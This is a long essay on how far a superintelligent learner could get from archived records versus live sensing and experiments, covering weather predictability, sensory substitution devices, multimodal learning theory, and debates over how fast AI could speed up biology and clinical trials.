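Estimates of D for the atmosphere vary a lot. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study whose simple model had a doubling time of five days. It also cites a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. If the present limit is about 10 days, that implies a doubling time of 1.5 days.

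The formula sets no final limit because it applies the same doubling time to errors of every size. In the atmosphere, however, smaller errors grow faster. An error in the position of a thundercloud can spread to the whole storm in an hour or so, while an error in a weather system thousands of kilometres wide takes days to grow. Measuring finer detail therefore extends the forecast by less each time.

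Suppose an error in systems of one size takes five days to spoil the forecast for systems twice as wide. In a standard theory of turbulence, this delay is 37 percent shorter each time the size halves. A learner that measures ever smaller systems perfectly gains these delays one at a time:

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + 0.79 + … = 13.5 days

The first five terms add up to 12.2 days, and all the others together add only 1.3 more. With these numbers, no sensor could extend the forecast beyond two weeks, however small its error.

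The five days are only an illustration, and the real limit is uncertain. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model, which first showed this behaviour, left out important atmospheric processes. Vonich and Hakim cite more detailed models in which the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim suspect that the limit on weather forecasting is much further off than two weeks. They used GraphCast, a forecasting network from Google DeepMind, and ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Knowing what weather had followed, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched it. Across 732 forecasts for 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases they fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather at once, and the forecasts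 stayed useful for 27.5 days. If small errors limit forecasts to two weeks, no starting conditions should have made that possible.

But nobody could have found these starting conditions without knowing the later weather, and they may not match the real atmosphere. When the team put them into Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment therefore seems to compensate for GraphCast's faults. The average adjustment also strengthened a tropical circulation that ERA5 appears to underestimate, which is probably a real correction. Applying only this average adjustment reduced the error by 1 to 2 percent.

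For fits beyond 14 days, the adjustments became too fine for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so the team switched to 64-bit numbers. No weather station measures temperature to seven digits. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt the two-week limit, but little reason to expect better sensors to extend forecasts far beyond it.

### What weather models get from archives

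Weather forecasting is an unusually good test of what a learner can get from stored measurements, because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. Networks such as GraphCast learn from about 40 years of ERA5 data how the atmosphere changes over the next 6 to 24 hours, and they forecast further ahead by using their own output as the next input. According to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, these networks now outperform the best physics-based models on many standard measures up to two weeks ahead and need far less computing.

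Few people expected 40 years of records to be enough to forecast weather from data alone. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records, roughly the time needed to find a past day whose weather matched today's across a whole hemisphere. The networks don't need such a match, because they can learn how one storm develops from storms in other places. The estimate was wrong because it was based on a poor way of using the records, and estimates of what a superintelligent learner could get from records might be wrong for the same reason.

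Forecasters have made progress on predictions beyond two weeks by giving up on detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a network to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matched the physics-based forecasts of ECMWF, the European weather centre, and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used one AI model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather to train a second. The second model learned to make a long-range forecast in one step instead of hundreds, though the artificial weather added no information about the real atmosphere. After some adjustment to real data, the model's forecasts were about as good as ECMWF's.

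Archives contain few examples of the most extreme weather. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) compared forecasts of 60 American heat waves and found that GraphCast beat a leading US physics-based system in most places. But GraphCast's forecasts were too cool before and during heat waves in every season, and Pangu-Weather's were too cool in every season except winter. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models failed to forecast extremes without precedent in their training data.

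An archive of past weather is of little use for forecasting without recent readings. Forecast errors show how much accuracy is lost without them, since a nine-day forecast uses only observations that are at least nine days old. Forecasts from the main version of Pangu-Weather stay useful for 9.3 days. If all observations stopped today, within a few weeks a model that had learned everything in ERA5 could do little better than predict the average weather for the date, apart from what it could infer from slow changes such as those in the ocean.

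Losing one source of readings does less harm. When ECMWF removed all aircraft reports from its physics-based system in a 2019 test, short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising height got up to 15 percent worse. A system that learned from observations alone might lose more accuracy. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that such a system would be vulnerable to interruptions in the observing network, and even to upgrades, because a new sensor may not give the same readings as the old one.

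Neural networks have so far forecast weather less well from raw observations than from heavily processed reconstructions such as ERA5. Networks trained on such reconstructions have overtaken the physics-based systems, but those that go directly from raw observations to forecasts still trail them significantly, according to Microsoft's *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026). One difficulty is that raw global observations are irregular and don't fall on a grid, as *DAWP* (2025) explains. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026) compares a new system that works from raw observations with GraphDOP, an earlier one from ECMWF. For several surface measurements, the new system's errors started larger and matched GraphDOP's only after five to seven days, when both systems' errors were nearing their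 maximum.

This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because ERA5 is more than a processed copy of the day's readings. Its makers fill the gaps using earlier observations and the laws of physics. A superintelligent learner could do this itself, so it should forecast at least as well from the raw readings as from ERA5. It might do better, since ERA5 arrives late and leaves out some observations.

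More detail can make today's networks worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested four official versions of the weather model Pangu-Weather, each trained to forecast a different interval ahead. The version that advances 24 hours per step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour per step did so for only 2.0 days. The hourly version feeds its own errors back in 24 times as often, which could explain some of the difference.

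Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a simplified system devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given every variable at every time step predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks given only the slow ones at longer intervals. The team thinks that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small, fast events without learning how quickly errors in them grow. This is a limitation of how these networks learn, since a better learner could ignore any detail that made its forecasts worse.

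### Predicting an outcome and steering it

Some critics argue that limits on prediction are also limits on intelligence. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence wrote that uncertainty accumulates so quickly that beyond some point, extra computing power no longer helps. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that there are such limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They could all read the same news, so the difference must have come mainly from how they used it. This is good evidence that there is room to improve on ordinary forecasters, though it doesn't show how much room there is above the best.

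Sotala also points out that people can imagine only about three causes interacting over about six steps, whereas a computer can simulate thousands. That helps only if the learner has good enough information about the causes. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask us to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could have predicted how. Sotala replies that the consequences of a surprise are often easier to predict than the surprise itself. Few people foresaw the attacks of 11 September 2001, but once they had happened, a good forecaster could have judged whether the United States would threaten the Taliban.

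Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, argue that even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power could not predict many chaotic systems for long, because prediction time grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurements, which can never be perfect. If the error in a bouncing ball's position doubles with every bounce, a sensor accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre allows the learner to predict the position to within a centimetre for about 13 bounces. A sensor accurate to the width of an atom extends this to about 27, and quantum uncertainty prevents the learner from going much further.

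Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system can remain predictable after the details have become unpredictable, as with climate. But in some systems, the typical behaviour also changes unpredictably. They suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. They have evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks, but leave open whether it affects the brain as a whole.

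A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that nobody should expect a machine to predict a person's exact thoughts days ahead, and that one would instead ask it for plans that work without such predictions. The commenter also objected that lacking omniscience doesn't mean having little room to surpass humans. Sotala similarly argues that an expert game player can't work out a winning strategy before the first move, but can beat a novice by responding better to each position.

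A broomstick balanced on end shows why acting can replace predicting. If it leans slightly, the lean doubles about every fifth of a second. Predicting which way it will have fallen after a minute, if nobody touches it, would require measuring the initial lean to within one part in 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Yet with some practice a person can keep it upright for a minute by watching it and moving a hand, because each correction requires a forecast of only a fraction of a second.

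This works only with a steady supply of new observations. Each time the error doubles, the person loses one bit of information about the lean, so the eyes have to supply at least one bit every fifth of a second, or five bits per second, for a broomstick that can fall only left or right. Control theorists have proved that no controller can keep it balanced with less, however intelligent the controller is. A learner could work out how to respond from a complete archive of other people's broomsticks, but it would still have to observe which way this one is leaning now. Steering therefore gets around much of Heninger and Johnson's argument, but only for a learner with direct sensing.

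Steering also requires a way to push hard enough and soon enough. A learner talking with someone can adjust after every reply, so it may be able to persuade them without predicting what they will say. But nobody can yet push a hurricane off course. Where steering is impossible, a learner can still look for plans that depend less on the forecast. A farmer choosing a crop in spring can't know how much it will rain in August, but the rain matters much less if the farm has a full reservoir.

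## What an added sense gives a learner that already has the records

A camera can show which way a broomstick is leaning now, which no library can. But much of what a camera could show is in the library already. The chain rule for mutual information separates the two. Let X be what the learner wants to know, R the records and S the readings from a new sense. Then

I(X;R,S) = I(X;R) + I(X;S|R)

The first term on the right is the information the records give about X. The second is what the new sense adds for a learner that already has the records. It equals H(X|R) − H(X|R,S), so it can never exceed H(X|R), the uncertainty about X that the records leave.

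Suppose X is the usual colour of a ripe banana. Anyone who has read widely knows it is yellow, so H(X|R) is close to zero and even a perfect camera can add almost nothing.

Suppose X is the shelf, out of eight, that now holds a particular cup. If all eight are equally likely, finding the cup takes three bits. Books about how people arrange their kitchens might rule out six of the shelves and leave the other two equally likely. The books would then have supplied two bits, and a camera would supply the third.

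Records can also make a sensor more useful. Suppose a light on a tank shows red or green, and only the manual explains which colour means the tank is full. Neither the light nor the manual alone gives any information about whether the tank is full, but together they give one bit, as with the encrypted message and the coin toss. A learner that had read every manual would therefore often get more from a sensor than we do.

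### A live camera and its archive

Even if the learner already has every photograph the kitchen camera took until yesterday, a live connection would add what is on the shelves now. If there is a 20 percent chance each day that somebody moves the cup from one of the two shelves to the other, yesterday's photograph provides only 0.28 bits about where the cup is now, and last week's provides less than a thousandth of a bit. Old photographs remain useful for learning things that don't change from day to day, such as what a ripe banana looks like.

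With a live camera, the learner can also choose where to look, such as at the two shelves it is unsure about. It can get the signal before anyone filters or compresses it, which matters if the filter discards unexpected data, as the trigger at CERN may do.

Finally, a live camera is a check on the books. Suppose they are right about the two shelves only 95 percent of the time, and the cup is otherwise equally likely to be on any of the other six. The uncertainty they leave is then

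H(0.05) + 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × log₂ 6 ≈ 1.37 bits

where H(0.05) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with a 5 percent chance of yes. The camera is now worth 1.37 bits instead of one, because it can also reveal that the books were wrong.

### Seeing through the back and the tongue

People have tried out new senses since the 1960s, when the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built a chair that let blind people feel the picture from a television camera. The team first announced the work in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969). *Seeing with the skin* (1970), by White, Saunders and colleagues, reports the results and describes the back of the chair, which held 400 vibrators in a 20 by 20 grid. Each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was bright. Since each was either on or off, one picture could carry at most 400 bits.

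The first users had to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no feedback, they were near chance even after 60 trials. With feedback, they reached 60 percent accuracy after 54 trials. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got every one right in the third block of 18 trials and answered in a second or less. If the wrong answers were split evenly between the other two shapes, 60 percent accuracy amounts to about 0.21 bits per trial and perfect accuracy to 1.58, so moving the camera gave users more than seven times as much information. Some of that gain must come from having more pictures of each shape. But users also needed movement to feel that the objects were in front of them, and described sensations on their backs when the camera was still.

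Learning to recognise 25 everyday objects, such as a telephone or a coffee cup, took longer. Users could need 15 minutes to recognise a new object at first, but often needed only ten seconds by its fifth appearance. Those with more than 40 hours of practice could describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another.

One of these experienced users was a blind psychologist who had taught students for years that things look larger as they come closer. One day, as an object moved towards the camera, he felt its image grow on his back and suddenly grasped the rule he had been teaching. He already knew the rule, but the camera let him apply it to an object in front of him, whose distance was not in any textbook. This is only an anecdote, and a learner that understood optics well enough might have recognized the rule in the growing image as soon as it was connected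 to the camera.

Bach-y-Rita later helped develop the BrainPort, which delivers the picture to the tongue as tiny electric shocks. *Performance of Real-world Functional Tasks Using an Updated Oral Electronic Vision Device* reports a trial with 17 people blinded by injuries, who had ten hours of training and then used the device for a year. By the end, they could pick out a named object from four familiar ones 91 percent of the time, with up to two minutes for each attempt. That accuracy corresponds to about 1.4 of the two bits needed to identify one object among four. Twelve people could walk round an obstacle, and seven could read at least six of ten short words, though the words were the same at every test. In an earlier and larger trial, *The Functional Performance of the BrainPort V100 Device*, 57 people used an older model for a year, with success rates of 91.2 percent for recognising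 objects and 57.9 percent for getting around.

None of the 17 people could do any of the tasks at the start, but the tests didn't allow a cane or a guide dog. A cane also finds obstacles and doorways, so for those tasks the BrainPort was mostly another way of learning the same thing. It seems to have given people new knowledge when they used it to tell whether the lights were on or to explore the art in a museum.

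People can also learn to recognise pictures by ear. The vOICe, a program by the engineer Peter Meijer, turns an image into sound by using pitch for height and time for position from left to right. In *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility* (2025), Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues taught this code to 20 sighted adults, a version with the two axes swapped to another 20, and an arbitrary tone for each picture to a third 20. Within half an hour, all three groups recognised practised pictures more often than chance. Only the groups with a systematic code also recognised new pictures more often than chance, with no clear difference between the two codes. Across all three groups, people got 60 percent of the practised pictures right and 30 percent of the new ones, when guessing would give 20 percent.

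These were simple black-and-white shapes. Kucinkas and colleagues mention another study of The vOICe that trained people on more complex images for 18 hours over three weeks. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) found in *Congenitally blind adults can learn to identify face-shapes via auditory sensory substitution* that, with systematic training, people blind from birth learned to identify cartoon faces by ear and to recognise some of the same features in new faces.

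### A sense of north

The feelSpace belt has a ring of vibrators, and the one nearest north buzzes. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023), Schmidt, König and colleagues had 27 people wear it about nine hours a day for six weeks. These people, wearing the belt, and 26 others who had never worn it then spent two and a half hours exploring a virtual city.

With the belt switched off, the wearers' typical error in pointing north was 80 degrees smaller than the others', but nobody had told the others where north was, so they could only guess. In the more informative tests, people pointed to buildings and found their way between them. The wearers' typical error in pointing was about 10 degrees smaller, and they typically reached their destinations 44 seconds sooner. The belt was on during these tests, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from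 a better mental map and how much from knowing where north was at that moment. Researchers had found no benefit in an earlier experiment, in which people had to find their way back over distances of about 20 metres.

Nobody in the comparison group had a compass, so we can't tell whether the belt teaches people anything a compass wouldn't. The belt may still be a better way to receive the information. Some wearers in earlier studies reported a strong feeling of "never getting lost again", according to *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations*.

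The difference between knowledge and convenience is clearer when the sensor detects something that people can't. In *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, Eagleman and Perrotta (2023) mention that Eagleman connected an infrared detector to a vibrating wristband and could easily find infrared cameras in the dark. The trial was informal, and they have ties to a company that makes such wristbands, but the claim is modest. The detector supplied the new knowledge, and the wristband was only a convenient way to deliver it to a human brain. A learner that runs on a computer would not need the wristband, because the detector's readings are already numbers.

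People also struggle to combine a new sense with an old one. If two independent measurements of a distance have noise σ₁ and σ₂, the best combination of them has noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Combining a measurement with a second one that is twice as noisy can still reduce the noise by about 11 percent. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) spent about an hour teaching 78 adults to judge distance from the pitch of a sound. The adults combined two familiar visual cues almost as well as the formula allows. When they had one visual cue and the new sound, they did no better on average than with the more precise of the two alone.

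Of the 63 people with usable results, 31 were more precise with sight and sound together. Chance alone would produce about half even if nobody had combined the two, though repeated tests suggested that people really did differ in whether they could. Nardini, Scheller and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* that adults generally adapt to new signals less readily than infants do. But a computer can apply the formula in one line of arithmetic, so there is no reason to expect this weakness in a superintelligent learner.

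### When a second kind of data provably helps

A second sense can make the first one easier to learn from, and the benefit can last after the second sense has gone. Lu (2023), in *A Theory of Multimodal Learning*, gives a simple example. A learner has to predict z from x, and the hidden rule is

y = θx, z = sin(1/y)

for some unknown number θ between 0 and 1. The learner already knows the form of the rule. If it can observe y as well as x, one example is enough, because θ is just y/x. From then on, it can predict z from x alone. Now suppose it never observes y, and its one example is x = 0.5 and z = −0.544. The true θ could be 0.2, but 0.54, 0.35, 0.17 and infinitely many smaller values would fit just as well.

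Lu concludes that adding a second kind of data, y, to a first kind, x, helps under two conditions. The learner must be able to work out y from x, and the task must be easier with y than without it. A copy of x would meet only the first condition. If x were pure noise, y might be very useful, but the learner could never work it out from x. When both conditions hold, the guaranteed limit on a learner's error can be lower by a factor of up to the square root of the number of examples.

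Part of this benefit arises because the extra sense compensates for the learner's limits. In Lu's example, a perfect reasoner with exact numbers could usually identify θ from a second pair of x and z, without observing y. A superintelligent learner might therefore need the extra sense less often than the theorem suggests.

*Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025) proved a result that intelligence can't get around in the same way. Photographs of a box taken from straight in front show its width but not its depth. A single measurement from the side would give information about the depth that a million more photographs from the front would not. The proof uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. In simple cases, the smallest possible variance of an estimate is one divided by the Fisher information, and the information from independent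 sources adds up.

Suppose the photographs provide 100 units of information about the width and none about the depth, and a second sensor provides one unit about each. The variance of the width estimate falls only from 1/100 to 1/101, while the variance of the depth estimate falls from infinity to 1. Gupta and colleagues proved that a second source helps even if the two sources never describe the same individual object, provided both depend on some of the same underlying quantities. The proof covers only linear models, but in their experiments, neural networks that classified images also did better after additional training on text that did not belong to those images, and adding audio helped further.

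More kinds of data don't always help in practice, because one can crowd out another during training. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) cites several studies of this problem. In *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), however, models that combined many kinds of medical measurement, such as heart traces, breathing tests and bone scans, did better than models with only one kind. The researchers suspect this depended on the large size of their dataset.

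### Whether pictures improve a model's grasp of text

Xu and colleagues compared finished models, which could not establish whether images had improved the models' knowledge, so researchers have since run controlled tests. *More Than Seeing* (2026) trained matching models with and without the visual content and gave both 15 text tests. The average scores were almost the same. The models trained with visual content did better in three of the six categories, including coding and common sense, but chance alone would produce about that many, so only large gains would suggest a real benefit.

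Text helps a model understand pictures much more than pictures help it with language. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers kept the visual training data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and every measure of visual understanding rose steadily. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also reports that language helped vision, while vision had little effect on language.

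The chain rule suggests a reason. The text tests mostly cover things that people have written down, so a model that has read enough text has little uncertainty about the answers left for pictures to remove. The pictures might contain a lot of detail about the dents and scratches on a particular cup, but none of these tests would cover that.

Images also contain some of the information found in text. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained only on images, without captions or labels, though some of the images included writing, such as signs. They showed each network images of 60 country names and ranked about 1,560 other written words by how similarly the network represented them. In the two largest networks, the capital was among the ten nearest words for 60 percent of the countries. Synonyms were in the top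 ten only 6 to 10 percent of the time, and in older networks almost no capitals or synonyms were.

One method of training on images did improve results on text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, gave four language models further training on scientific papers. One version of each model trained on plain text that software had extracted from the pages, and another trained on images of the same pages. The researchers tested both versions on questions that contained only text. The version trained on images scored higher in all 16 comparisons, usually by a few points or less. On a set of difficult science questions, for example, the Qwen 3.5 model scored 79.3 percent after training on images and 76.2 percent after training on the extracted text. The images also took about a quarter as many tokens as the extracted text.

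The advantage disappeared for mostly plain text and was largest for material with many figures, equations and tables. Software that extracts text from a page loses or garbles much of that content. This is good evidence for giving a learner the original record, but not evidence that the learner needs a new sense, since the page images were second-hand records too.

Sometimes a picture adds no information but still makes a problem easier. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order, and asked models how many of each shape there were. The program determines the picture, so I(X;S|R) is zero. Yet models from two older open families, Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral, did well with the picture. With only the program, they did badly, no better than versions of the same models that had never trained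 on images.

When Singh and colleagues examined the models' internal activity, the versions with visual training showed no more visual structure than those without it. Visual training had not taught the models to form a picture from a description, so the problem was not that they formed one and ignored it. The researchers then trained a model to produce the internal activity that the picture would have caused, given only the program. This improved its counting, even on drawings more complex than those it had trained on. A superintelligent learner would presumably do this without special training, or run the program and look at the result.

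### Getting the information out of an image

A sensor adds only the information that the learner can extract from its readings. If the kitchen camera shows the cup clearly but the learner misreads the picture one time in ten, it gets 0.53 bits instead of one. Current models often make such mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt. Across all the models, 73 percent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mostly miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction.

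The 73 percent applies only to this exam. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had got wrong, and 58 percent of the questions came with an image. An AI model assigned the causes of the errors, though a second model arrived at nearly the same share. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a separate test of visual judgement, attributes 53 percent of failures to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something the picture did not show directly.

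More thinking helped little with perception. Kelly and colleagues counted a question as solved only if a model answered all four versions of it correctly on all four attempts, so one mistake in 16 answers meant failure. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on mathematical and step-by-step problems fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent. Its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent, although even the higher score left plenty of room for improvement.

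People could answer the questions, typically in about a minute, so the information was in the images, and the models must have lost it somewhere between the image file and the answer. If a network's first pass over an image discards the detail that separates two overlapping keys, later reasoning can't recover it. The exam also didn't allow tools, so the models couldn't crop or enlarge part of an image for a second look, much like the first users of the vibrating chair before they could move the camera.

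The models also aren't worse than people at every visual task. In *FlowBench* (2026), people and models answered questions about where objects were after something had moved. On questions that depended on judging whether objects were within a certain distance, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 85.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the two did not answer exactly the same questions. In Kelly's exam, GPT-6 Astra had a visual score of 73.9 percent, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2 percent. Misreading images therefore looks like a weakness of particular systems that better training can reduce, and a superintelligent learner might rarely do it.

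Such a learner could practise on billions of stored photographs before anyone connected it to a camera, but it would have no such archive for an entirely new kind of sensor. It might work out from physics roughly what the readings should mean. To learn the quirks of the actual device, though, it would have to move the sensor around and see how the signal changed, as the people in the chair did.

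## How fast knowledge could grow when tests take time

Some tests take seconds, such as moving a sensor to see how the signal changes, but finding out whether a drug makes mice live longer takes two or three years, because that is how long mice live. In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly argued that waits like this rule out the sudden burst of discovery that some people expect from superintelligence.

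Kelly was answering a scenario in which a machine smarter than people learns to design proteins in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories that make them, and two days later receives parts that assemble themselves into a nanomachine. He predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such a machine appeared. A cell's metabolism is slow, and nobody can hurry it. A simulated cell could run as fast as the computer allowed, but someone would have to check it against real cells. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expected AI to speed up science, and hoped it would do so significantly, but he denied that the results could be instant.

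Part of the scenario has since come true, and the result partly supports both sides. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins quickly and without new experiments, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent 50 years collecting. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) points out that cancer researchers have no comparable archive, and that much of what they need to know depends on changes that take years in a living body.

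### What instant thought would save

Suppose thinking takes 60 percent of a project and waiting for tests takes the other 40 percent. If the thinking became instant, the project would take 40 percent of its former time, so it would run 1/0.4 = 2.5 times faster. More generally, if thinking takes a share p of the original time and becomes k times faster,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up for three kinds of project.

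| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, a learner that thinks ten times faster than people already gets most of the benefit of faster thinking. These figures are too high if researchers do some of their thinking while a test is running, because making that thinking instant saves no time.

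Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published, so instant design would have saved only two days.

For drugs in general, OpenAI puts the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development. If everything before the first trial took no time, a new drug would still take about 8.3 years, 1.4 to 1.8 times faster than now. But only 7.9 percent of the drugs that enter trials reach approval. A learner that sent only successful drugs into trials would get nearly 13 times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials, although each would still take about eight years to arrive. Kelly's argument is about that delay and doesn't limit how much could arrive after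 it.

The formula also assumes that the project needs the same tests as before, one after another. If waiting took 40 percent of the project's original time, a tenfold speed-up would require cutting the waiting to a quarter of its original length, even with instant thought. Much of the critics' dispute with Kelly is over whether a superintelligent learner could do that.

### A century of biology in ten years

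Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts most of Kelly's premises but expects much faster progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he lists what would hold back a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between theories. Some systems are chaotic. Laws and habits slow things down, and physics sets absolute limits. Amodei thinks we should ask how much extra intelligence is worth when something else is scarce. He compares this to an air force that is short of planes and so gains little from more pilots.

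Amodei estimates that powerful AI would produce about 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He also estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Amodei thinks many of them could have been made years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, which biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a tool for editing genes.

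Biologists found the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR in 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and the gene-editing tool based on them followed in 2012. A better thinker might have guessed the sequences' purpose much sooner, but would still have needed several of the experiments in between.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. These views are consistent because the time each experiment takes is a separate limit from the number that can run at once. If a mouse experiment takes six months, a learner can run ten in succession in five years but only two in one year. It can also run as many at once as its mice and laboratories allow. More laboratories can therefore greatly increase the progress made in five years without making one year long enough for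 a century's worth.

Some critics find this forecast too cautious, and others find it too optimistic. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one writer asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress than Amodei because he gives more weight to human failings and to legal and institutional constraints. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* objects that biology lacks the high-quality datasets such an AI would need, and that Amodei mostly leaves out the general tools needed to get them.

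### Why better drugs don't always mean faster trials

Clinical trials are where these disagreements become most concrete. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to see any effect. A standard formula supports him. If a drug multiplies the rate of some event, such as a broken bone, by h, the number of events a trial has to wait for is about

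4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln h)² ≈ 42 / (ln h)²

where 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose 12,000 people take part, half of them get the drug, and 2 percent of untreated people break a bone each year.

| Reduction in fractures | Fractures needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,800 | 17 years |
| 30% | 330 | 1.6 years |
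| 50% | 88 | 6 months |

A drug that works five times as well can finish its trial more than 30 times sooner. But the formula depends on the size of the drug's real effect, not on how sure its designer is that it works. This is the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo's main point against Amodei, who said in a 2026 interview that trials might come to take one year. Teslo explains in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a trial's chance of success and the time it takes are separate variables, and that better drug design mainly improves the chance of success.

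She uses osteoporosis drugs as her test case. Tests in rats whose ovaries have been removed predict the human response to these drugs so well that 83.7 percent of the final, large-scale trials succeed, against 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. An existing treatment may already prevent many fractures, leaving less for a new drug to improve, and even a drug with a large effect needs years of follow-up to rule out harm that appears late.

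A trial can finish sooner if it measures something that changes early, such as bone density, instead of waiting for bones to break. But someone must first show that the early measure predicts the later outcome. Teslo reports that it took 12 years to get bone density through the official process for osteoporosis trials, mainly because companies held the data separately, few people had a reason to pay for the work, and the regulatory route was long and unclear. AI could help find such measures, but the evidence for them has to come from human trials that take as long as they do now.

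Amodei has kept his main forecast, and in February 2026 he was 90 percent confident that his "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years, according to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. He has also called for regulators to approve very good drugs faster and conceded that AI companies have yet to deliver the benefits they promised the world, as Transformer reports.

Kelly has not changed his mind about experiments either. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he again called it a fallacy to think that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In The Technium's *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, he grants that language models learned a surprising amount of reasoning from human writing, but he suspects that making them bigger will bring diminishing returns and that real breakthroughs will require systems that keep learning.

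### Four ways to spend less time waiting

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, argues that a superintelligence could shorten the wait. Its historical examples are inventions people could have made much earlier. The ancient Greeks and Romans had what they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Such cases are good evidence that people overlook possibilities open to them, but we can learn less from them about questions on which the evidence is really missing.

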